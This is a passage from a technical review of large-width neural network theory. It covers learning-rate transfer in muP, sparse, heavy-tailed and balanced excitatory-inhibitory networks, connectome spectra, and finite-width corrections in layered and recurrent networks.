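Derived rules worked better for Gated Delta Networks, another architecture with a running state. In *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, Liu and Gu (2026) calculated that the weights controlling the gates need learning rates of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the gates' scalar parameters need rates of order $\sqrt{N}$. Neither exponent is standard in muP. With these rules, learning rates transferred across widths under both AdamW and gradient descent, whereas they did not transfer under SP.

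### Does the infinite-width limit explain transfer?

The best evidence for this view is that the limit can be used to predict exponents before they are measured. Haas and colleagues calculated different exponents for two loss functions, and experiments confirmed both. The predicted growth of the updates was already accurate at widths of 512 and below, so the limit also applies to networks of modest width.

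Transfer of the best learning rate across widths is, on its own, weaker evidence for muP. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that once someone has fitted a formula for the best learning rate at each width, dividing by that formula leaves a constant that transfers by construction. Several parameterisations with different limits also transfer well in practice, so transfer does not distinguish muP from them.

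The limit also fixes the number of training steps as the width grows, but developers usually train larger models for longer. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, the number of steps grows as $N^2$. Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls roughly as the cube root of the number of tokens, which the fixed-step limit cannot predict. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments with 20 tokens per parameter, transfer became more sensitive to errors as weight decay increased. How weight decay should scale in this setting is still unknown.

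The limit is therefore a good guide to stability and early training, but it does not yet explain why a learning rate transfers over a long run. Kosson and colleagues' account suggests a test. If large batches break muP's assumptions, its original exponents should hold for longer when the batch is small compared with the width.

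## Networks that need a different normalisation

The $1/N$ rule assumes that the number of inputs to each neuron grows with the network, that the average weight is close to zero, and that the weights are independent with finite variance. Biological networks violate several of these assumptions. Some violations change only the meaning of $N$, while others change the power of $N$ or the form of the limit.

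### Sparse wiring

If each neuron receives input from only $K$ of the $N$ others, its fan-in is $K$, so the existing connections need variance $g^2/K$. Two randomly chosen neurons are connected with probability $K/N$, so the variance over all pairs, including the unconnected ones, is still $g^2/N$. If $K$ grows with $N$, even slowly, the input to a neuron becomes Gaussian as before.

If $K$ stays finite, the input remains a sum of a few terms, and its distribution depends on the shape of the weight distribution. With random wiring and an average of four inputs, about 2% of neurons receive no input, and a neuron with eight inputs has twice the input variance of one with four. *Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (Touboul, 2026) reviews proofs for random graphs in which every connection has weight $1/K$. The input to each neuron becomes deterministic if and only if $K$ grows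 without bound. For finite $K$, a neuron's inputs, their inputs and so on form a random tree with almost no short loops, so the theory has to describe this tree instead of one typical neuron.

The onset of instability is less sensitive to $K$, as the simulations by Doyon and colleagues showed.

### Neurons with very different numbers of connections

The number of connections per neuron, or degree, varies widely in real circuits. In *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026), Zenari, Taffarello and colleagues analysed 1,965 neurons from a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The number of inputs per neuron was roughly log-normal, and its natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.69. Pairs of neurons connected in both directions were about eight times as common as in a random graph of the same density.

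Their model has weights of variance $g^2/K$, where $K$ is now the mean degree, and a correlation $\rho$ between opposite couplings. When $K$ is large, a neuron of degree $k$ obeys

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + g\sqrt{\frac{k}{K}}\,\eta(t) + \rho g^2\,\frac{k}{K}\int_0^t R(t,s)\,\phi(h(s))\,ds.$$

This is the mean-field equation for correlated couplings, with two factors that depend on the degree $k$. There is now one typical neuron for each $k$. The averages that determine $\eta$ and $R$ weight each neuron by its degree, because well-connected neurons send output to more others.

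For $\rho = 0$, the silent state becomes unstable at

$$g^2\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[k^2]}{K^2} = 1.$$

In a random graph with a mean degree of 100, the critical gain is 0.995, close to the usual value of one. For log-normal degrees, the critical gain is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the degree. The mouse value of $\sigma = 0.69$ would lower it to 0.79. The first patterns to become unstable are concentrated on the best-connected neurons.

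This reduction depends on the same neurons having many inputs and many outputs. Zenari and colleagues use undirected links to keep the theory simple, so every neuron has as many inputs as outputs. In a directed network, the average product of a neuron's input and output counts would replace $\mathbb{E}[k^2]$. If the two counts were independent, this average would be $K^2$ and the critical gain would return to one.

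Degrees also affect how fast neurons fluctuate, but only if the two couplings between a pair of neurons are correlated. In a large network with independent Gaussian couplings, all neurons have the same timescale, whereas timescales in the cortex vary between neurons. Varying the degree alone does not change this, because it only rescales each neuron's input. If the correlation $\rho$ is positive, however, the feedback a neuron receives from its own past activity is proportional to its degree, so hubs fluctuate more slowly. If this feedback is strong enough, hubs have two preferred states and switch between them only occasionally.

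Zenari and colleagues found that the relative spread of timescales stayed about constant up to 10,000 neurons. With independent heavy-tailed couplings, the spread shrank as the network grew. Their model with the measured mouse wiring also produced a broad range of timescales, and neurons with more inputs had slower activity, as in recordings.

It is less certain that the mechanism is strong enough in the cortex. In a sparse network, $\rho$ is roughly the product of two correlations, one between the presence of the two opposite connections between a pair of neurons and one between their strengths. The first correlation is 0.197 in the mouse data, so $\rho$ could be at most about 0.2, and the effect of degree on timescales is weak when $\rho$ is small.

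### Excitation and inhibition that cancel

If the average weight is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ instead of $1/K$, the mean input to a neuron grows as $\sqrt{K}$. *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits* (van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky, 1998) showed that a network can still settle into moderate activity, because excitation and inhibition cancel.

Each neuron in their model is either active or silent, and is active when its input exceeds a threshold of order one. It receives input from about $K$ excitatory and $K$ inhibitory neurons, and $K$ is large but much smaller than $N$. The connection strengths are $w_{ab}/\sqrt{K}$, where $a$ is the receiving population and $b$ the sending one, and there is a constant external input of $\sqrt{K}X_a$. If fractions $r_E$ and $r_I$ of the two populations are active, the mean inputs are

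$$u_E = \sqrt{K}\,(X_E + w_{EE}r_E - w_{EI}r_I), \qquad u_I = \sqrt{K}\,(X_I + w_{IE}r_E - w_{II}r_I).$$

If either bracket were positive and of order one, nearly all neurons in that population would be active. If it were negative, nearly all would be silent. Moderate activity requires both brackets to be zero, up to corrections of order $1/\sqrt{K}$. This is the balance condition, and its solution is

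$$r_E = \frac{w_{II}X_E - w_{EI}X_I}{w_{EI}w_{IE} - w_{EE}w_{II}}, \qquad r_I = \frac{w_{IE}X_E - w_{EE}X_I}{w_{EI}w_{IE} - w_{EE}w_{II}}.$$

Both fractions are positive if

$$\frac{X_E}{X_I} > \frac{w_{EI}}{w_{II}} > \frac{w_{EE}}{w_{IE}},$$

a condition that *Synaptic Plasticity in Correlated Balanced Networks* (2020) also gives. The weights do not need fine tuning, because the activity adjusts itself. If inhibition is too weak, more neurons become active, including inhibitory ones, until the inputs cancel.

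The fluctuations remain of order one. The number of active excitatory inputs differs from its mean by about $\sqrt{Kr_E}$, and each input contributes $w_{EE}/\sqrt{K}$. Adding the inhibitory inputs gives a variance of

$$w_{EE}^2\,r_E + w_{EI}^2\,r_I$$

for an excitatory neuron, whatever the value of $K$.

For example, if $w_{EE} = w_{IE} = 1$, $w_{EI} = 2$, $w_{II} = 1.5$, $X_E = 0.2$ and $X_I = 0.1$, the balance condition gives 20% activity in both populations. At $K = 10{,}000$, an excitatory neuron receives about 40 units of excitation and 40 of inhibition, and its net input has a standard deviation of one. If the threshold is one, 20% activity requires a mean net input of 0.16. This mean input arises because $r_E$ and $r_I$ differ from their balanced values by amounts of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, which the factor $\sqrt{K}$ in the input amplifies to order one.

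The fluctuations could explain why cortical neurons fire irregularly in a living brain but quite regularly when an experimenter injects a constant current. With weights of order $1/K$, thousands of inputs would average out to a nearly constant current. In the balanced state, the mean input is below threshold and fluctuations of order one trigger the activity. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found that this activity is chaotic and that correlations between neurons vanish in the limit of large networks.

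The balance condition is linear, so doubling the external input doubles the activity of both populations, even though each neuron's response is strongly nonlinear. *Response variability in balanced cortical networks* points out that the condition involves only the average rates, not correlations between neurons.

But cancellation alone does not show that a network has strong weights. *Analysis of the stabilized supralinear network* (2012) derives approximately the same condition for a network whose neurons' responses grow faster than linearly with their input, and whose inputs are only of order one. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the size of the cancelling inputs with what remains after they cancel.

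### Purely excitatory and purely inhibitory neurons

Most biological neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so the entries in each column of the weight matrix have the same sign. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) shows that one can ignore this constraint when studying the balanced state in the large-$N$ limit. However, the constraint greatly affects the eigenvalues of the weight matrix.

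Rajan and Abbott studied matrices in which a fraction $f$ of the columns have mean $\mu_E/\sqrt{N}$ and the rest have mean $\mu_I/\sqrt{N}$. All entries have variance $1/N$ around these means, and the overall mean, $f\mu_E + (1-f)\mu_I$, is zero. If each weight were excitatory or inhibitory independently of the others, the difference in means would add to the variance, and the eigenvalues would fill a disc of radius

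$$\sqrt{1 + f\mu_E^2 + (1-f)\mu_I^2}.$$

With 80% excitatory weights, $\mu_E = 1$ and $\mu_I = -4$, this radius is 2.24. When all the weights in a column share a mean, most eigenvalues stay in a disc of radius one, but a few lie outside it, at positions that vary from matrix to matrix.

The expansion used for low-rank additions explains these outliers. Let $J$ be the random part of the matrix, $m$ the vector of column means multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, and $u$ the vector of ones. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ outside the disc satisfies

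$$1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\frac{m^{T}u}{\lambda} + \frac{m^{T}Ju}{\lambda^2} + \frac{m^{T}J^2u}{\lambda^3} + \cdots\right).$$

The first term is zero because the means balance. The second term vanished for additions with entries of order $1/N$, but the entries here are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so the term is of order one and varies with the draw of $J$.

Rajan and Abbott removed the outliers by requiring $Ju = 0$, so that the random parts of each neuron's incoming weights sum to zero. Every term in the expansion is then zero, and the equation has no solution. Under this condition, strengthening excitation and inhibition in a balanced way does not change the eigenvalues. But the condition must hold for each neuron separately, which is stricter than balance on average.

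If the excitatory and inhibitory variances differ, the squared radius of the disc is $N$ times the average variance. With 80% of columns at variance $1/N$ and 20% at $6/N$, the radius is $\sqrt{2}$. The eigenvalues are denser near the centre and sparser near the edge, so the network has fewer slowly decaying patterns of activity.

### Weights with infinite variance

Heavy-tailed weights do not by themselves require a different power of $N$. Touboul simulated noisy networks with log-normal weights of variance proportional to $1/N$. With 8,000 neurons, the networks' distance from the mean-field prediction was only 4% above the error expected from sampling. He also proved the mean-field limit in continuous time, averaged over the weights, when the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. His proof extends the discrete-time result of Moynot and Samuelides, but the log-normal case still has no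 proof.

When the variance is infinite, the weights must be scaled by a different power of $N$. Suppose an unscaled weight exceeds $x$ in size with probability $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is less than two. The expected number of weights larger than $x$ is then $Nx^{-\alpha}$, which equals one when $x = N^{1/\alpha}$, so the largest weight is of order $N^{1/\alpha}$. If the signs are random, the sum is of the same order, so the weights must be divided by $N^{1/\alpha}$. The sum then approaches a stable distribution with the same power-law tails as the weights, which is the Cauchy distribution when $\alpha = 1$.

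Each neuron then has, on average, $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$ incoming weights larger than $\varepsilon$, however wide the network is. The table gives values for a network of 10,000 neurons.

| Weights | Typical size | Inputs per neuron with weight above 0.1 | Largest weight in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance $1/N$ | 0.01 | 0 | about 0.06 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.002 | 32 | about 460 |
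| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.0001 | 10 | about 10,000 |

Most heavy-tailed weights are much smaller than Gaussian ones, but a few strong connections determine most of a neuron's input. The sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights no longer converges to a fixed number, and in Touboul's simulations it varied between neurons by several orders of magnitude. The population still has predictable statistics, but each neuron's behaviour depends on its few strongest inputs.

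In Touboul's proposed limit, the input to a typical neuron is

$$\eta(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_k\,\Gamma_k^{-1/\alpha}\,\phi(h_k(t)),$$

up to a constant. The $\varepsilon_k$ are random signs, the $h_k$ are independent copies of the typical neuron's own trajectory, and $\Gamma_k$ is a random number close to $k$ for large $k$. The strongest connection therefore has a strength of about one, and the $k$-th strongest about $k^{-1/\alpha}$. Touboul proved that this self-consistent equation has a solution for every $\alpha$ between zero and two, and simulations agree with it. Nobody has yet proved that the network converges to it.

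### Chaos with heavy-tailed weights

In the infinite-width limit, a heavy-tailed network of hyperbolic tangent neurons has no silent phase. To see why, let $q_t$ be the scale of the preactivations at time $t$ in a discrete-time network. The average of $|\phi|^\alpha$ replaces the mean squared activation as the order parameter:

$$q_{t+1}^{\alpha} = g^{\alpha}\,\big\langle|\phi(q_t z)|^{\alpha}\big\rangle,$$

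where $z$ is a standard stable variable. For weak activity, $\phi(q_tz)$ is close to $q_tz$ until $|z|$ reaches about $1/q_t$. The average of $|z|^\alpha$ up to that point grows as $\ln(1/q_t)$. So for any gain, however small, sufficiently weak activity grows. The activity that results may be negligible, though. For Cauchy weights and $g = 0.1$, this equation predicts preactivations with a typical size below one millionth.

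In a finite network, the number of neurons limits the average instead, and the logarithm of $1/q_t$ becomes a logarithm of $N$. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* shows that such networks do have a sharp transition, at a critical gain that falls as

$$g^* \propto \frac{1}{(\ln N)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

For Cauchy weights, increasing the network from a thousand to a million neurons roughly halves the critical gain. Even a very large brain would therefore be far from the infinite limit. The derivation assumes the weights are redrawn at every step. In simulations with fixed weights, the critical gain varied between networks but stayed around the predicted value.

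Above the threshold, chaos develops more gradually than in Gaussian networks, so the network stays close to the transition over a wider range of gains. The chaotic activity also has fewer dimensions. For $\alpha$ below one, the simulated networks became stable again at large gains.

The nonlinearity also matters. *Edge of chaos and avalanches in neural networks with heavy-tailed synaptic weight* (2019) found that Cauchy networks with binary neurons do have a transition in the infinite limit. Near this transition, activity spreads in avalanches through the strongest connections, like a branching process in which each active neuron activates about one other.

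### Layered networks with a random kernel

Heavy-tailed weights also change the Gaussian process limit of layered networks. *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) proves that a deep network whose weights and biases have stable distributions converges to a stable process, whose values at any set of inputs have a joint stable distribution. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends this result to other weight distributions with the same kind of tails, and to networks with both light-tailed and heavy-tailed layers.

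A symmetric stable variable is equivalent to a Gaussian variable with a random variance. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) uses this to describe the infinite-width limit as a Gaussian process with a random kernel. The kernel is fixed in advance when the weights are Gaussian, but when they are heavy-tailed, Bayesian inference can favour kernels that fit the data, so the infinitely wide network can still learn a representation. This addresses Neal's objection that individual hidden neurons lose all importance in the Gaussian limit.

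### A measured connectome

Maps of whole neural circuits, called connectomes, make it possible to test the assumption of independent weights. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the connectome of a fruit fly's central brain, with 18,028 neurons, with an independent random matrix of the same size. They measured how evenly the singular values $s_a$ are spread by

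$$\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\big(\sum_a s_a^2\big)^2}{\sum_a s_a^4},$$

which is one if all singular values are equal. For an independent matrix, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives 0.5. The fly's value was 0.18, equivalent to about 3,200 equally strong components instead of 9,000.

To find out how this affects activity, they built random matrices from many rank-one components of different strengths. The number of components grows in proportion to $N$, unlike in the low-rank networks of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic. If the components' input and output directions are independent, a single neuron follows exactly the same equation as in a network with independent weights of the same variance, so you couldn't tell the two networks apart by recording one neuron.

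It does show up in the activity of the population. Near the transition to chaos, a spectrum like the fly's would reduce the dimension of the activity to about 22% of its value for independent weights. For 10,000 neurons at a gain of 1.2, the dimension would be about 4 instead of 19.

The real connectome departs further from independence because its input and output directions overlap strongly, especially for matching components. Random directions would have overlaps of only about 0.007. These overlaps feed a neuron's activity back to it, as correlated couplings do, so the single-neuron equation also changes. Even a model with overlaps between matching components does not reproduce all the isolated eigenvalues of the fly's matrix. Clark and colleagues did not compare their predictions with recorded fly activity.

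Testing the exponent in the $1/N$ rule would require measurements of synaptic strength in comparable circuits with different numbers of inputs per neuron. A connectome is not enough, because it gives the weights at only one network size.

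## Finite width: the size of the corrections

In a network of finite width $N$, the order parameters vary between random draws of the weights by order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and their averages over many draws differ from the large-$N$ limits by order $1/N$. Both errors can become much larger if the depth or the amount of training data grows with the width.

### Fluctuations and shifts

In the first hidden layer of a rectifier network, the preactivations for a given input are independent Gaussian variables with variance $q$. The mean squared activation $A$ is an average of $N$ terms, each with mean $q/2$ and variance $5q^2/4$, so its relative standard deviation is $\sqrt{5/N}$. This is 22% at a width of 100 and 2.2% at a width of 10,000.

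The typical size of a preactivation in the next layer is proportional to $\sqrt{A}$. Because the square root is concave, an increase in $A$ raises $\sqrt{A}$ by less than an equal decrease lowers it. The average of $\sqrt{A}$ is therefore below its limiting value by a fraction of about $5/(8N)$, or 0.6% at a width of 100. At that width, $\sqrt{A}$ also fluctuates by about 11% from network to network, so the shift can be seen only by averaging over many networks.

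The same powers of $N$ hold throughout training. In the path integral, the integrand $e^{-N\mathcal{L}}$ is approximately Gaussian near the saddle point, so the order parameters have covariance $\Sigma/N$, where $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. The higher derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ contribute to the shifts of order $1/N$. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) works out $\Sigma$ for the feature kernels, gradient kernels and predictions of networks in muP.

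### The leading departure from a Gaussian

An untrained network's output is exactly Gaussian only in the limit. With one hidden layer and independent Gaussian output weights $a_i$ of variance one, the output is

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(h_i).$$

For a fixed hidden layer, $f$ is Gaussian with variance $A$. But $A$ varies between draws, so the distribution over all draws is a mixture of Gaussians with slightly different variances. Since $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[A]$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^4] = 3\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]$,

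$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2} - 3 = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathbb{E}[A]^2} = \frac{3}{N}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi^4]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]^2} - 1\right).$$

The excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is zero for a Gaussian and $15/N$ for rectifiers. For cosine neurons with random phases, the example in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023), it is only $1.5/N$, because the cosine is bounded and its square varies less between neurons.

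To leading order, the probability density of $z$, the output divided by its standard deviation, is the Gaussian density multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{\kappa}{24}\,(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3).$$

For a rectifier network of width 100, the finite-width correction raises the output density by about 2% at the centre, lowers it by about 1% at one standard deviation and raises it by 19% at three standard deviations. The Gaussian approximation is therefore worst for rare, large outputs.

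Different outputs of one network are uncorrelated, but they are independent only in the limit, because at finite width they share the same random $A$.

In deeper networks, the variance and the correction in one layer determine those in the next. Yaida derived the general recursion in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019), and *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) applies the same kind of expansion to trained networks. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) proves that the cumulant of order $2k$, a measure of non-Gaussianity for $k \geq 2$, is of order $N^{1-k}$, so later terms are smaller, with the sixth cumulant of order $1/N^2$. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a Gaussian density times a fourth-order polynomial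 correction approximates the joint distribution of any finite set of neurons.

### Depth and width together

Each layer adds its own fluctuation to those of the layers before it. In a linear network with Gaussian weights of variance $1/N$, a layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussian variables. This factor has mean one and variance $2/N$. The factors from successive layers multiply, so their logarithms add, and after $L$ layers the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about $2L/N$.

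Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a general version that covers rectifier networks. Let $Z$ be the factor by which the network multiplies the mean square per neuron of a small change in its input. If the layers have widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$ and critical weight variance, then $\ln Z$ is approximately Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } -\frac{\beta}{2}, \qquad \text{variance } \beta = c\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_\ell},$$

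where $c$ is 2 for linear networks and 5 for rectifiers. The shape of the weight distribution adds only a term of order $1/n_1$. Narrow layers dominate the sum, so a single layer of width 10 contributes as much as a hundred layers of width 1,000.

For a rectifier network with 50 layers of equal width, the formula gives:

| Width | $L/N$ | $\beta$ | Median of $Z$ | Middle 68% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
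| 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.06 to 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.54 to 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.99 | 0.84 to 1.2 |

The average of $Z$ over draws is one at every width. But at a width of 100, most draws shrink the signal, and a few draws with a large $Z$ keep the average at one. We can therefore infer little about an individual deep, narrow network from the condition $\chi = 1$.

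The limit of $Z$ depends on how width and depth go to infinity. If the width goes to infinity first, $Z$ tends to one for any depth. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, $\ln Z$ falls by about $1/N$ per layer in the linear case, so the signal shrinks to zero for almost every draw of the weights. If both grow in proportion, $Z$ stays random, with a log-normal distribution.

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin use the ratio $r = L/N$ to divide networks into three regimes. When $r$ is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is accurate. When $r$ is small but not negligible, the first correction in $1/N$ is enough. When $r$ is large, the differences between draws are too large for any such expansion. They argue that most practical networks have a fairly small ratio. They also describe representation learning as a finite-width effect, but this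 is true only for the kernel limit they start from, since muP networks learn features at infinite width.

Residual connections let a network be deeper at the same width. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose the layers are linear and each added branch has a factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\,W^{\ell}x^{\ell}.$$

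One layer then multiplies the squared length by

$$1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{L}}\,\frac{x\cdot Wx}{|x|^2} + \frac{1}{L}\,\frac{|Wx|^2}{|x|^2}.$$

The second term is random, with variance $4/(LN)$, and the third is close to $1/L$. Over $L$ layers, the variance of the logarithm of the squared length adds up to about $4/N$, whatever the depth. For 50 layers of width 100 it is about 0.04, compared with 1.0 in the linear network without residual connections. The squared length grows by a factor of about $e$ in total. Taking the width and depth limits in either order gives the same result. Without the factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$, the squared length would double at every layer and the variance would again grow in proportion to $L/N$.

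Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, calculated finite-width corrections of order $T/N$ for recurrent and layered networks, where $T$ is the number of time steps or layers. They found that the corrections change the depth to which information travels but, contrary to their expectation, do not appear to shift the critical gain. They advise scepticism about the lack of a shift because their expansion breaks down at the critical point.

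### Training data in proportion to width

If the weights in every layer, including the output, have variance $1/N$ and the number $P$ of training examples is fixed, the hidden features keep their random initial statistics as $N$ grows. The features adapt if $P$ grows in proportion to $N$. Helias and colleagues study this limit for Bayesian networks, in which learning means keeping the random weights that agree with the data.

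A linear network with one hidden layer shows how this works. Let $K$ be the matrix of average products of a hidden neuron's preactivations for each pair of training inputs, before training. Let $y$ be the vector of targets and $Q$ the mean squared output weight $a_i$. If the network fits the targets exactly and the inputs have at least $P$ dimensions, the average feature kernel after training is

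$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)K + \frac{y\,y^{T}}{NQ}.$$

Every entry of the added matrix is of order $1/N$, but the matrix has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is $|y|^2/(NQ)$, which is of order $P/N$. With targets of $\pm 1$, $Q = 1$ and a width of 1,000, this eigenvalue is 0.01 for 10 examples and 1 for 1,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the hidden layer represents the direction of the targets much more strongly than before, although no entry of the kernel has changed by more than about 0.001.

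The scale $Q$ changes too. Before training, a value of $Q$ away from one has a probability that falls exponentially in $N$. The evidence from the data for a particular value grows exponentially in $P$. When $P$ is fixed, the random initial distribution wins and $Q$ stays at one. When $\alpha = P/N$ is fixed, both exponents are of the same order, and the most probable value satisfies

$$Q^2 - (1-\alpha)\,Q - \alpha s = 0, \qquad s = \frac{y^{T}K^{-1}y}{P}.$$

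The number $s$ is 1 if the targets are as large as the outputs of a random network. If they are twice as large, $s = 4$, and $Q$ is 1.03 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and 2 at $\alpha = 1$.

In this example, the average prediction is the same as in the Gaussian process limit, because $Q$ cancels in the formula for kernel regression. Only the prediction's uncertainty changes. Helias and colleagues also treat nonlinear networks. They give one theory that rescales the kernel and a more flexible one that lets it change shape, and show how the two are related.

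Taking the width to infinity before the amount of data would miss these effects. The order of limits also matters in muP, even though features there adapt with a fixed amount of data. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) note in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* that the infinite-width limit with fixed data overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model, because an infinitely wide network can fit any finite dataset perfectly.

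With proportional scaling, learning can also proceed in sharp steps. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) considers a target network whose width is proportional to the input dimension $d$. A feature of strength $v$ becomes learnable when $(P/d)\,v^2$, divided by the sum of the noise and the remaining error, exceeds a threshold that depends on the nonlinearity. As the amount of data grows, the network learns the features one after another, starting with the strongest.

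### Recurrent networks near the transition

In an infinitely large hyperbolic tangent network, activity begins exactly at $g = 1$. In a finite one, the order parameters fluctuate most near this point. van Meegen, Kühn and Helias (2021), in *Large-Deviation Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, calculated the variance of the mean squared activation between draws of the couplings, assuming slow activity. For the hyperbolic tangent just above the transition, their formula gives a relative standard deviation of about

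$$\frac{0.71}{(g-1)\sqrt{N}}.$$

At $g = 1.1$, this is 22% for 1,000 neurons and 7% for 10,000. It reaches 100% at $g - 1 = 0.71/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.02 for 1,000 neurons, which is a rough estimate of the width of the blurred transition.

Van Meegen and colleagues tested the theory on networks of 10,000 neurons with the error function as the nonlinearity, and it matched the simulated fluctuations very well over a range of gains. The theory failed very close to $g = 1$ because some finite networks settled into periodic activity instead of chaos. This is consistent with the simulations by Doyon and colleagues, in which the silent state became unstable well before chaos began.

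Finite size can also cause behaviour that does not exist in the limit. With a nonlinearity that allows both a quiet and an active state below $g = 1$, an infinite network would stay in one state forever, but a network of 750 neurons at $g = 0.95$ switched between the two.

Mean-field theory also becomes less accurate near a transition caused by a nonzero mean coupling. Dick, van Meegen and Helias (2024), in *Linking network- and neuron-level correlations by renormalized field theory*, simulated noisy networks of 1,000 neurons with $g = 0.5$ and a mean coupling of $J_0/N$. Mean-field theory predicts that the autocorrelation decays quickly, with a single time constant. As $J_0$ approached one, the simulations showed an additional slow tail, because fluctuations of the average activity decay slowly there. A simple $1/N$ correction underestimated the tail, and matching it more closely required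 including the feedback between the average activity and the individual neurons.

Away from transitions, the large-$N$ theory can be accurate even for quite small networks. In 2025, Mato and colleagues compared their theory with simulations of 50, 100 and 200 neurons that had fixed weights and a constant random input to each neuron. The average variance of the outputs, the typical covariance between two neurons and the dimension of the activity agreed well with the large-$N$ predictions. The spread between simulations fell roughly as $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$, probably because averaging over the random inputs leaves mainly the variation in the sum of the $N^2$ squared weights, and this variation is about $1.4/N$ relative to the sum.

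In 2026, the same group found much slower convergence for activation functions that grow as $|x|^p$ instead of saturating. With $p = 0.6$, autocorrelations for 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons nearly coincided at a gain of 0.4 but differed noticeably at gains of 2 and 3.6. Mato and colleagues explain that rare large fluctuations can grow larger without saturation.

They also measured the share of the population's variance along its single most variable direction. For $p = 0.6$ and a gain of 5, the average share over five networks was 19% with 2,000 neurons, 39% with 4,000, 11% with 8,000 and 8% with 12,000. Stopping at 4,000 neurons would have suggested the wrong trend. For $p = 0.8$ and a gain of 3.5, the share still ranged from 17% to 49% among networks of 12,000 neurons. These results show that 12,000 neurons are too few to reach the limit for this quantity, not that the limit fails.

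### Trained networks of different widths

If a trained network is close to its infinite-width limit, making it wider should change very little. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested this in muP, mostly with each training example used only once. The width needed for nearly identical loss curves depended on the task:

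| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | one pass through 5 million images | about 128 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text | one pass | about 4,000 |

Practical networks often reach these widths. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288. Besides having similar losses, wide networks gave similar outputs for individual test examples and had similar feature kernels, preactivation distributions and attention patterns. These similarities are stronger evidence for a common limit than equal losses, because very different networks can have the same loss.

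On ImageNet and text, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then separated, with the narrower ones falling behind first. The width needed to match the limit therefore increases with training time.

Differences between draws explain only part of the gap. Suppose the infinitely wide network makes an error of $\Delta$ on some example, and finite width shifts the average prediction so that the error becomes $\Delta + b/N$. The squared error of the average prediction is then

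$$\Delta^2 + \frac{2\Delta b}{N} + \cdots,$$

so the shift changes the loss by order $1/N$, just as the variance between draws does. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the variance but not the shift. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, such averages did worse than a single wide network, and for narrow networks the shift was much more important than the variance.

Part of the shift is a change in how fast networks learn. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that finite width significantly altered the timescale of training in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, even after averaging over many networks. They attributed this to a harmful correction to the average neural tangent kernel. Their $1/N$ theory described simple tasks well, but larger datasets and more realistic tasks seemed to need higher-order terms.

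*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that width affected the speed of training more than its outcome. Neural collapse is a late stage of training in which the features of all examples in a class become nearly identical. In layered networks trained on MNIST, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 reduced the time to collapse from 383 to 257 epochs but changed the size of the features at that point by only 13%.

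Strong feature learning can make a finite network deviate less or more from its infinite-width limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that it reduced the variance of the final kernel and predictions in networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, the variance of the kernels could grow greatly from layer to layer when feature learning was strong.

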